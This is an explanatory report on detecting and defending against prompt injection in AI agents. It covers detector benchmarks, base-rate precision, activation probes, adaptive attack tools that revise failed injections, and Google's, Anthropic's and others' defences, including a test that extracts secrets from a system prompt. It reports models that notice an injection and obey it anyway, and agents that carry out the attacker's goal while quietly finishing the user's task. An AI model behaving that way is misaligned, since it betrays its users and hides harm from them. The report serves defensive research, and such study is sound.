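Some agents navigate using screenshots of the page, and an attacker can put words in an image, where text detectors can't read them. The screenshot version of BrowseSafe-Guard examines a small image of the whole page and then overlapping strips at full width, and again takes the highest score. It reached an F1 of 93.32 with a false-positive rate of 6.08%. The best of the four general models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had an F1 of 78.70 and a false-positive rate of 28.08%. All four were small or inexpensive models, so the result does not show how GPT-6 Astra would perform on the same screenshots. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 78.43 on accessibility trees to 37.53 on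 screenshots, so a buyer should not assume that a detector will perform as well on images as it does on text.

Checking several forms of a page catches more attacks than checking one. The open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.70% of attacks with the best single form and 87.68% when an alarm on any of the three text forms counted as a detection. False alarms would also increase, but Chen and colleagues do not report by how much.

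### What the test leaves out

The live collection includes an attack only if Perplexity's classifier or a keyword pattern flagged the page and most of the models' votes then agreed. BrowseSafe-Guard's 98% recall therefore applies only to attacks that other detectors had already flagged. Its recall on all the attacks the agent encountered could be much lower. Estimating that recall would require carefully searching a random sample of unflagged pages for injections, and the study includes no such sample.

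The wording of the attacks suggests the same thing. Chen and colleagues class 37,095 of the 38,675 injections (96%) as explicit commands, and only 398 as camouflaged to read like ordinary content. Real attackers may rarely use camouflage, but a classifier and a list of keywords would also be likely to miss it. In the first BrowseSafe study, more than 20 detectors averaged about 85% accuracy on explicit attacks and 75% on camouflaged ones.

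The test pages also resemble the training pages. Both sets include all 24 types of attack and all 12 types of website. Exact repeats are uncommon, because the live injections include more than 30,000 distinct texts, but a text with a few words changed counts as distinct. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections on the public web. If the same is true of the pages Perplexity's agent reads, many test attacks are variations on ones the detector trained on.

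Other studies have measured detection without this advantage. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, a detector's F1 fell from 100% on a random split to 77.9% when the researchers kept three types of attack out of training. Zhang and colleagues reported that the first BrowseSafe detector fell from 90.5 to 86.3 on new types of attack, and to 78.8 on attacks in parts of the page where it had never seen them. It did slightly better on unfamiliar websites than on the ordinary test. New places to hide an instruction may therefore be a bigger problem for such a detector than new websites.

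Every live injection in BrowseSafe++ has a date, so researchers could train a detector on the 2025 attacks and test it on later ones. This would be a stricter test, because in 2026 the team found 133 combinations of attack type, position and goal that it had not seen in 2025. Chen and colleagues recommend such dated tests, but their reported results for BrowseSafe-Guard use the ordinary split.

Perplexity has an interest in the outcome because it sells a browser agent and needs people to trust it. Its researchers chose the pages, designed the test and trained the winning detector. They also published unfavourable results for the detector, which makes their findings more credible, but an independent test on another company's traffic would be stronger evidence.

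### Why most alarms are false

Half the pages in the test contain an attack. On the web, hardly any do, and this changes what an alarm means. Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Out of N pages, πN contain attacks and the detector flags πrN of them. It also flags (1 − π)fN of the harmless pages. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and N cancels:

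`precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)`

If an agent reads 100,000 pages and 100 contain an attack (π = 0.001), BrowseSafe-Guard catches 98 of them. It also flags 1.35% of the 99,900 harmless pages, or about 1,349 false alarms, so about 7% of its 1,447 alarms are real. GPT-6 Astra, with a recall of about 96.5%, catches nearly as many attacks but raises about 14,306 false alarms.

| Detector (HTML) | Attacks caught out of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
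| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98 | 1,349 | 6.8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, stricter threshold | 97 | 829 | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80 | 4,026 | 1.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97 | 14,306 | 0.7% |

F1 also depends on the base rate because it includes precision. With the same error rates and one attack in 1,000 pages, BrowseSafe-Guard's F1 would be about 13 instead of 98. A published F1 is a poor guide to how reliable a detector's alarms will be in use unless the test has a realistic share of attacks. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over better to real use, provided the pages are similar to those in the test.

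If a browser agent blocks every page its detector flags, a false alarm stops it from reading a page it needs. For a task that takes 20 harmless pages, and assuming independent errors, BrowseSafe-Guard would block at least one page in 24% of tasks, and GPT-6 Astra in 95%. An agent that used GPT-6 Astra this way would be close to useless.

The assumed rate of one in 1,000 is high for the web as a whole. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. At that rate, one in 1,700 BrowseSafe-Guard alarms would be real. Their figure is a lower bound because they searched for known phrases and would have missed injections in unusual wording, other languages or images. The archive also leaves out pages behind a login, such as email and shared documents, where agents do much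 of their work.

Many of the injections they found were also fairly harmless. The most common template asked the model to return random numbers. Google scanned the same archive and found pranks, attempts to promote a business and requests that AI systems stay away, with only a few attempts to steal data. Most matches from a simple search were articles about prompt injection, which a detector also has to let through. Malicious attempts, however, increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

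The base rate can be far higher in some applications. If applicants learn that a company screens CVs with a model, perhaps 2% will hide an instruction. With BrowseSafe-Guard's error rates on HTML, about 60% of the alarms would be real. At a base rate of about 1.4%, half of the alarms would be real. The same detector could be a nuisance in a general browser but quite useful in an application for recruiters, though it would need testing on CVs first.

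A detector that takes little compute can also pass the pages it flags to a more accurate model, much as SCOUT passes doubtful inputs to a large model. If GPT-6 Astra examined only the 1,447 pages that BrowseSafe-Guard flagged, and the two models made independent mistakes, about 95 attacks and 193 harmless pages would remain flagged, so a third of the alarms would be real. The actual gain would probably be smaller, since both models are likely to misclassify the same harmless pages.

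### Detecting an injection and resisting it

Chen and colleagues tested whether a model that can recognise injections this well still needs a separate detector. They gave 15 models two jobs. In the first, the model judged whether a page contained an injection. In the second, it acted as an agent and carried out a user's task with the same page, and another model decided whether it had followed the injected instruction.

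The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these (74.15%), the same model had flagged the page when asked only to detect attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.83% and GPT-6 Astra on 1.59%. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, missed the injection and followed it on 18.95% of pages.

Across 5,200 runs of models summarising web pages, Khodayari and colleagues found six where, in the same answer, the model pointed out the malicious instruction and obeyed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

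These results favour a separate inspection step. An agent in the middle of a task has to read the page, keep track of what the user wants and choose its next action, and nothing forces it to stop if it detects an injection. An inspector only has to decide whether the page contains an injection, and ordinary code can then block the page. Having each model check the page first in a separate call, and blocking everything it flagged, would have prevented about three-quarters of these cases.

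However, the agents were more likely to follow injections because they had instructions to carry out every step themselves without pausing for confirmation. The judging model also counted partial compliance, such as adopting a tone specified only in the injection. Full success was much rarer in a separate experiment, where the original injections achieved their whole goal against Sonnet 5 in 2.05% of tasks.

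The 74.15% is also partly due to how readily the models flag pages. Sonnet 5 flagged about 98% of the attacked Markdown pages, so it was bound to have flagged nearly every injection it followed. But it also flagged 21% of the harmless pages. An application that used Sonnet 5 to screen the pages it reads would reject about a fifth of the harmless ones, which is the practical reason to train a dedicated detector.

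### Revised attacks and an agent behind the detector

The injections in BrowseSafe++ were fixed texts. When the team replayed them against seven agents, on 1,024 tasks each, they succeeded in between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks. A real attacker can change a text that fails, so to make the test fair, the team built BrowseSafe-Adapt, software that revises an injection after a failure and stops after 64 attempts.

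The attack success rate rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. It was lowest for Sonnet 5, followed by GPT-5.5 at 65.23%, and exceeded 75% for each of the other five agents. Attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, succeeded less often against Sonnet 5 (7.90%) and GPT-5.5 (28.52%) than attacks that only had to change the agent's answer. A task counted as a success for the attacker if any attempt worked, so these rates describe a persistent attacker who can see how the agent responds. An attacker who leaves a comment on a forum usually can't see those responses.

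The team then put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of one of the weaker agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector checked the Markdown version of each page and replaced any page it flagged with a notice that it had blocked the content.

| | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original injections that succeeded | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
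| User tasks completed when there was no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, but successful attacks fell by only about two-thirds, from 41 tasks to 14. If it had blocked effective and ineffective injections equally often, about two successes would have remained. The effective injections may have been harder to detect. Blocking a page can also achieve the attacker's goal if that goal was to stop the agent from using the page.

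The detector flagged 6.93% of harmless pages in this experiment. If one page in 1,000 contained one of the original injections, an agent reading 100,000 pages would lose access to about 6,900 harmless ones, and the detector would prevent two or three successful attacks. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much damage one successful attack could do.

The detector mostly delayed revised attacks. The average number of attempts rose from 9.73 to 16.98, counting each failure as 64 attempts. An attacker who kept trying would usually have succeeded, although giving up early would have led to failure more often with the detector in place. Of the 862 attacks that worked on the protected agent, 848 were on pages that the detector had passed.

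The user would often have had no sign that anything was wrong. Among the successful attacks on the protected agent, 194 changed something in its workspace, and in 182 of those the agent also completed the user's task.

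## Detectors that read the model's internal state

Chen and colleagues found that agents often follow an injection that the same model would flag if asked to look for one. Some researchers therefore look for traces of injections in the numbers a model computes as it reads.

### Activations and probes

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer of the model in turn updates that list using the earlier tokens, and the numbers it produces are called activations. The activations at the last token of the prompt can reflect the whole prompt, and they help determine what the model generates next.

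A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's activations hold, and later turned them into safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

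`score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))`

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If h has 2,048 numbers, the probe has 2,049 parameters, compared with 22 million for the smaller Prompt Guard 2. The probe also reuses activations the model already computes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in their work on jailbreaks, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model with almost no extra computation.

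A text classifier judges wording, which the attacker chooses. But a model can follow an injected instruction only if the instruction changes its activations. A probe that recognised this change could catch the polite email asking for sales figures, even though its wording doesn't look suspicious. The activations also depend on the user's task, so the same sentence can produce different activations when the user asks the model to translate it and when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. This suggests that the activations contain the information needed to detect an injection, but a simple probe may not find it, or may find something else that happens to separate the training examples.

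### TaskTracker and Attention Tracker

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, introduced TaskTracker, which records the activations at the last token twice: after the model has read only the user's task, and again after it has also read the outside text. The detector examines the difference:

`Δ = h(task + outside text) − h(task)`

A large change is normal, since the model has read a whole document in between. The researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish changes caused by clean documents from changes caused by documents with an inserted task. The inserted tasks in the training data were harmless, such as trivia questions, but the test included jailbreaks and malicious requests. The AUROC, called AUC in earlier sections, is the chance that a random attack scores above a random harmless input. It was above 0.99 on all six models tested.

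TaskTracker seems to respond to how the model treats a text. It flagged questions phrased as direct instructions more than the same questions occurring naturally in a passage, and the signal weakened when the prompt included an instruction to ignore any instructions in the text. However, the clean documents were mostly encyclopaedia-style paragraphs, and the method treats any instruction in outside text as a problem, even a harmless one, so an office inbox would be a much harder test.

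*Attention Tracker* detects injections using the model's attention weights. A model has many attention heads, each of which distributes its attention separately. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that in some heads, the last token of the prompt normally attends strongly to the developer's instruction, but during an injection its attention shifts to the attacker's instruction. They call this the distraction effect.

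To find these heads, they took 30 ordinary sentences and compared each head's attention to the instruction with and without a crude injection at the end. They kept a head only if the two sets of values were far apart:

`mean(normal) − 4·sd(normal) > mean(attack) + 4·sd(attack)`

where sd is the standard deviation. The detector then averages the attention to the instruction over the chosen heads and raises an alarm if the average is too low. If the recruiters' instruction usually receives 60% of the attention in these heads but only 20% with a certain CV, the CV is suspect. The method needs no training on real attacks, and its AUROC was up to 10% better than that of earlier detectors on two public datasets. Kinds of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the instruction, so the method may measure something closer to obedience than to suspicious wording.

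### Five signals compared

In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested that possibility. They work at Operant AI, a security company. They adapted five methods to the same prompts and ran them on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B:

- PIShield, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to separate injected prompts from clean ones.
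- Attention Tracker, which here scores the outside text's share of the attention that the task and the outside text receive together.
- An exposure probe from Dong and colleagues, which reads the activations just before the model replies. It learned from simulated agent runs whether the latest tool result contained an injection.
- A role probe based on the work of Ye and colleagues, which measures how much the outside text resembles a system prompt in the model's activations.
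- The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, an Anthropic method that translates activations into words the model may be about to use. A classifier then looks for concepts such as "injection", "fake" and "fraud".

Each model received 2,000 attacks embedded in outside content, along with a task such as summarising that content. A GPT-5.6 model judged each response twice, and a further pass settled disagreements and doubtful cases. An attack counted as successful only if the response materially did what the attacker wanted, so quoting the injection or warning about it did not count. There were 800 successful attacks on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

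The researchers then compared each group of attacks, successful and unsuccessful, with the same 1,000 harmless inputs, which had the same format as the attacks. The table gives the AUROC for each comparison.

| Method | Qwen: all | Successful | Unsuccessful | Gemma: all | Successful | Unsuccessful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
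| J-lens | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

On Qwen, PIShield and Attention Tracker had almost the same overall score, but PIShield was good at detecting attacks that failed and poor at detecting those that worked, while Attention Tracker was the opposite. On both models, PIShield and J-lens ranked unsuccessful attacks further above harmless inputs than they ranked successful attacks, and the other three methods did the reverse.

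Gupta and Tembey suggest that the model easily recognises a blatant injection and so rejects it, while it recognises a subtler one less strongly but is influenced more by it. To follow an instruction, the model also has to draw on it when composing its reply, which Attention Tracker measures fairly directly. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fully account for the exposure probe's results. Like PIShield, that probe learned to detect whether an injection was present, and it reads the activations at nearly the same point, yet it did better on successful attacks.

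The two groups of attacks may also differ in wording. To get more successes, the researchers replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, all of which had an added sentence presenting the injection as authoritative. These replacements make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma and 7% of those on Qwen. Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was about 0.25 on both models, so the added sentence probably doesn't account for most of it. Other differences in length or style could still matter.

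The study set no thresholds, so these scores don't give false-positive rates. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at a low false-positive rate, as the first Prompt Guard did. Attention Tracker, with an AUROC of 0.949, could therefore still raise too many false alarms for practical use.

### Presence and takeover

The study's most useful contribution is to distinguish whether a prompt contains an injection from whether the injection has taken over the model. If a CV contains a hidden instruction that the model ignores, a presence detector should flag the CV, but a takeover detector should not.

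An operator deciding whether to block input needs presence detection. The recruiters' company would want to quarantine the CV even if its current model ignores the instruction, because a later model might obey it and because the attempt is relevant to judging the applicant. The operator should still measure recall separately on attacks that succeed. With PIShield on Qwen, the overall recall figure would hide a weakness on those attacks.

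An operator deciding whether to stop an action needs takeover detection. Suppose an agent reads a web page with a crude injection, ignores it and goes on to book the train its user asked for. Cancelling the booking because an injection was present would protect nobody, and it would let anyone halt the agent by leaving one on a page it reads.

A takeover detector has to separate successful attacks from failed ones. The table doesn't test this, because it compares each group only with harmless inputs. Gupta and Tembey cite a more direct test, *BASIS* (2026) by Qin and colleagues. Its presence detector had an AUROC of 1.000 across six models, but only 0.707 when the researchers used the same score to predict which attacks would succeed. A probe trained on attack outcomes reached 0.953. Anyone building a takeover detector should therefore train it on outcomes, which requires running the attacks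 and recording what the model does.

A probe can act before the model replies, but it cannot keep text away from the model, because the activations exist only once the model has read the text. *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes on live models, lets a probe read the last token of the prompt or every token the model generates, and then let the model continue, flag the output or abort it. Reading the last prompt token suits a decision about input, while reading each generated token could catch a model that starts to go wrong while writing a tool call. The J-lens detector in the October study used some of the response, so it could not have blocked that response before it began.

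The study also tested takeover only in written answers. Its models had no tools, so it is unknown whether these signals would work as well when an agent is about to make a payment during a long task.

### What a probe may learn instead

Probes can learn shortcuts just as text classifiers do, and the usual tests may not reveal them. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) examined the method behind the exposure probe on six open models in AgentDojo. In the standard test, the harmless examples come from other points in the same attacked conversations. Injections appear at predictable steps and make the tool's output longer. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and length, with no text or activations, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes.

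The researchers then compared each attack with the same moment in a conversation without the injection, and with a harmless notice in the attack's formatting, much like the page pairs in BrowseSafe++. In the median model, the standard probe flagged 80% of the clean moments and 98% of the harmless notices. Adding such examples to the training data and using a slightly different classifier cut these rates to 17% and 11%. The improved probe still flagged a third of ordinary instructions meant for people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

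Kale and Vishwanath see probes as a first filter that sends suspicious text to a slower check. If 1% of tool outputs contain an attack, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million outputs to that check, and the improved probe would send 74,000. At one second per output, the check would take 88 hours with the standard probe and 21 with the improved one. With a stricter threshold that flagged 1% of normal outputs in the applications used for training, the improved probe caught 95% of successful attacks in those applications and 82% in new ones.

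Reading activations may not have been necessary. A simple text classifier based on word frequencies separated these attacks from the clean moments at least as well as the probe did. The text classifier caught only 38% of successful attacks in new applications when it kept its threshold from the old ones. When the researchers reset the threshold using each new application's normal outputs, it caught 87% and the probe 74%. The probe's main advantage was therefore that its threshold still worked in a new setting. The researchers did not compare the probe with a stronger text detector such as Prompt Guard 2, or test attackers who craft text to make the activations look harmless.

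### Who can read the activations

All these methods need access to the model's internals. The model's provider has that access, and so does a company that runs an open model on its own servers. A network gateway like Microsoft's can't run a probe on the model because it receives only the text, and neither can a company that rents a closed model, because it receives only the output.

A company could run a second, open model on the same text and probe that one instead. This might detect an injection, but it would not show whether the closed model had followed it, since the two models can respond differently. DataSentinel's detection model has the same limitation. Even a company with full access needs a separate probe for each model. The fast software that normally computes attention doesn't return the weights Attention Tracker needs, so Gupta and Tembey had to use a slower method.

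Anthropic is the provider most likely to be using such probes against injection in production. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic says it runs "prompt injection probes across many of our products" to inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Kale and Vishwanath cite these as an example of activation-based probes, but Anthropic's own descriptions don't specify what the probes read and would also fit a separate text classifier.

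The card reports tests by Gray Swan, a security firm, which trained attack software on 40 coding tasks against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on newer ones, with 200 attempts per task. The probes reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 90.93% to 18.21% for Claude Opus 5, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% for Claude Sonnet 5. The drop may be smaller for Sonnet 5 because the attacks that still work on a more resistant model are also harder for the probes to detect. With the probes on, at least one attempt succeeded in all 40 tasks for Opus 5 and in 35 for Sonnet 5. In tests where the model controlled a computer through its screen, the probes made no difference for Opus 5 with extended reasoning, where only 0.18% of attempts succeeded with or without them.

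According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an alarm from the probe in its coding agent only adds a warning to the model's context, so a false alarm needn't interrupt the work. A separate classifier then checks the more consequential tool calls and can block them. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, so an injection in a web page can't reach it directly. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, which Anthropic counts as false alarms, and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

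This classifier judges whether the user authorised the action, so it does not have to determine whether an injection has taken over the model. It also needs no activations, so a company that builds an agent on a closed model can use it. In browser tests that Anthropic published in July 2026, the probes and the classifier together reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning from 31.5% to 0.08%. Anthropic did not report how much of that reduction came from the probes.

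## Google's tests of Gemini against attackers who adapt

Gray Swan developed its coding attacks on older Claude models and ran them unchanged on newer ones. Most tests of detectors also use a fixed list of attacks. The tester runs them all against the defended system and counts how many succeed. Such a test is easy to repeat and useful for comparing two versions of a product, but it usually makes a defence look stronger than it is.

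The attacks on a fixed list were usually written for other targets, and the defence's developers may have trained on the same public collections. Each attack is also tried only once, whereas BrowseSafe-Adapt revised the texts that failed and so raised success rates from at most 4% to at least 30%.

The result also depends on which attacks are on the list. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed five fixed attacks against Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Spotlighting cut the success rate of one attack from 25.2% to 17.4%, but left another at about 46%. A tester who used only one of these two attacks would conclude that marking stops either nearly a third of successful attacks or almost none, depending on which one they used.

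As He and colleagues point out, an "adaptive" attacker may be one who knows how the defence works or one who revises an attack after seeing it fail. A capable attacker will be both. An outsider who emails an attack to a company seldom sees how the company's assistant reacts, but can often subscribe to the same assistant and practise on it.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a joint study from October 2025, found that most of the published defences it tested failed against adaptive attackers.

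### A simulated assistant with private data

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models against attackers who adapt. The researchers simulate an assistant that can call tools and has access to an invented user's private data. The user makes an ordinary request, and while carrying it out the assistant reads text that an attacker controls. The attack succeeds if the assistant discloses the private data to the attacker. Software writes the injections, observes what the assistant does and revises the ones that fail.

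The researchers compared eight defences on Gemini 2.0, using both fixed and adaptive attacks in a single case involving a calendar and the user's passport details. One defence was to mark text that came from outside, but the model can still follow instructions in marked text. An attacker who keeps revising the injection will eventually find wording that works despite the marks, if such wording exists. Another defence was to have the model check itself, but a revised injection can influence the check as well as the answer.

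Adaptive attacks did at least as well as fixed ones in 16 of 24 comparisons. Fixed attacks did better in the other eight, probably because the automated search missed attacks that were already available. An adaptive attacker could reuse those attacks. If a fixed attack succeeds in 30% of cases and the adaptive search finds one that succeeds in only 20%, the defence still fails at least 30% of the time. A defender should therefore use the higher of the two rates and treat it as a minimum, because a more patient or skilful attacker might do better.

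The comparison covers one case and a model that is now several generations old. Google DeepMind's list of technical summaries, *Model cards*, now includes Gemini 4 Argon, whose card is dated October 2026. The results are better evidence about how to test a defence than about how easily an attacker could deceive Gemini today.

### Training the model on attacks

Google also used adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. The developers collect successful injections, put them back into the tasks where they worked, and train the model to carry out the user's request and ignore the injection. The protection is then part of the model, so it needs no separate inspector. Only someone who can change the model's weights can do this, which is a drawback for most companies.

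Google DeepMind applied the method to Gemini 2.5, which it called its "most secure model family to date" in *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025). The training made attacks less likely to succeed, but adaptive attackers could still find injections that worked.

Adam Gavish of Google's security team later wrote that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a cycle in which staff, automated attackers and paid outside researchers look for new attacks. Google adds these to a catalogue, along with attacks published by others. A model then writes variations on each attack, and Google uses them to retrain its detectors and Gemini itself. To measure an improvement, Google simulates attacks on applications such as Gmail with and without the new defence.

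Retraining takes time, so Google handles urgent cases by changing rules, such as which links an answer may contain or which tools the assistant may use in succession. An administrator can change these rules through a configuration update. Gavish says training has reduced the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient at ordinary work, but gives no rates.

Google says it gave the more recent Gemini 3.5 Flash, which can operate a computer through its screen, targeted adversarial training against injection. According to The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen*, Google's announcement did not support this with published research or test results. Google DeepMind's July 2026 model card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, describes continuing work on resistance to jailbreaks, a related but separate problem.

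### When more attacks produce a weaker agent

In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether a developer who finds more successful attacks ends up with a safer model. They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. PISmith looked far better against Qwen3-4B. It succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

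The researchers then trained copies of the model on each collection and tested them on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, using three attacks that were not in the training data. Two of the attacks were adaptive and could make about 250 attempts per task. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack did best. It also includes results for a third collection, which the researchers gathered with their own tool, PIPETTE.

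| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In imitation training, the model learns to repeat what it did on the same task when there was no attack. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the task and receives a reward based on the result.

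PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four rows, but this is thin evidence that training on more attacks can weaken an agent. The agents differed by eight hijacked tasks in the first row (19 against 11) and by only one or two in the others. PISmith's collection for Llama-8B was also barely larger than RL-Hammer's, with 1,783 injections against 1,671. According to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are higher than they would be on a random selection. The results do show that a developer cannot judge training data by counting successful attacks.

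The likely explanation is that the attacks were near-duplicates. An attack tool rewarded for each success gets no extra reward for finding a second method once one works. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, so a tool can satisfy them by rewording one attack. A model trained on thousands of such attacks may learn to resist one method and remain vulnerable to others.

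To check this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They condensed the descriptions into a list of basic methods, then had another model grade, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a set of attacks that neither tool had produced. For RL-Hammer's attacks, the grade levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. For PISmith's, the grade stayed flat or fell slightly after the early rounds, even though the tool kept finding successful injections.

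PIPETTE uses the same kind of grade to reward variety:

`novelty reward = s × (1 − E)`

Here s is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, and E is how fully the methods already on the list explain the attack. A successful attack that rewords a known one and has an E of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1, while a successful attack with an E of 0.2 gets 0.8. The tool updates the list as it goes, so it can't keep getting rewarded for the same discovery. Its coverage grade reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-8B.

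Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the lowest attack success rate in every row of the table, although its collections were the largest, at 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama-8B. A large collection is therefore not a problem if its attacks vary. The three tools also sampled attacks differently, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

The finding matters for any developer who, like Google, expands a catalogue of attacks by generating variations. Gavish reports that a faster process generated 75% more synthetic data, which is a measure of quantity. Google splits this data into training and validation sets. Unless all the variations of an attack stay in the same set, validation will overstate how well a defence handles new methods.

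### Resisting an attack without giving up

A model can also become hard to hijack because it has become less capable. With no attack present, Llama-8B completed 40.2% of AgentDojo's tasks before imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks and 15.5% afterward. Some of its apparent resistance may therefore have come from giving up on tasks, since an agent that gives up doesn't carry out the attacker's instructions either.

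Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't entirely prevent this. He and colleagues gave the agent a reward for the whole task:

`reward = u × (1 − a)`

where u is 1 if the agent completed the user's task and a is 1 if it carried out the attacker's. An agent that ignores the injection but stops too early receives 0, the same as one that obeys the attacker. The reward doesn't indicate which mistake it made or where.

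PIPETTE's training method adds feedback on each token. After the agent has produced a response, the same model calculates how likely each token would have been under two different instructions, one to ignore the injection and one to follow it:

`token reward = log( p(token | told to ignore) / p(token | told to follow) )`

If a token has a probability of 0.6 when the model is told to ignore the injection and 0.1 when it is told to follow it, the reward is log 6, or about 1.8. If the probabilities are reversed, the reward is about −1.8. The developers can calculate this reward in training because they inserted the injection and know exactly where it is. The agent also learns to check whether the latest text tries to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's request.

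After the full training, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of 97 harmless tasks, up from 60, and Llama-8B completed 40, up from 39. These differences are too small to count as improvements, but they suggest that the training did little harm.

Adaptive attacks succeeded much less often against the trained agents. Training cut the success rate of the stronger of two adaptive attacks from 17.5% to 2.5% for Llama-8B, from 70% to 5% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Llama-8B's rate was low before training because it often lacked the competence to complete tasks, whether its users' or an attacker's, and not because it was secure.

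The remaining successes amount to one, two and four tasks out of 40. The attacks could have been stronger, since a model with only 4 billion parameters wrote them. They also used general-purpose instructions that contained nothing about PIPETTE, so they adapted to the agent's responses but not to how it had been trained. An attacker with a better model and knowledge of that training would probably succeed more often.

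In the same study, training had an advantage over inspection. With five fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B, PIGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 33.3% to 3.3%, but the agent completed only 33.8% of user tasks during attacks, down from 44.5%. When the detector raised an alarm, it discarded the whole tool result, including the information the user needed. The PIPETTE-trained agent cut the attack success rate to 0.5% and completed 57.9% of the tasks, because it could ignore an injected sentence in an email and still use the rest. A company that rents a closed model can't train it this way, but its inspector could remove only the suspicious passage, if it can locate that passage reliably.

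### Nine defences and three secrets

A defence can also check the model's output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) compared this approach with the alternatives. The researchers put three invented secrets into a chatbot's system prompt: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. An automated attacker then tried to get the chatbot to reveal them through direct injection, sending ten messages per round and using the replies to revise its attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, powered both the attacker and the chatbot.

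The researchers tested nine configurations, including one with no defence. They scored each reply from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret and smaller amounts for the chatbot's assigned name and for phrases copied from the system prompt. A campaign ended when a reply scored at least 0.9, the value of all three secrets, or after 500 rounds.

| Defence | Round in which a reply scored at least 0.9 |
| --- | --- |
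| Screening of user messages by rules and a language model | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| A stated ranking of instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Check on the chatbot's output | Never |
| All of these together | Never |

Four of the five defences that failed relied on the chatbot's model to protect itself. The fifth, screening user messages, is what "runtime prompt inspection" normally means, and it failed first. The inspector's rules and its separate Gemini classifier together lasted fewer than 400 messages. Each figure comes from a single campaign, so the order could change in a repeat, but the result still counts against inspecting input alone.

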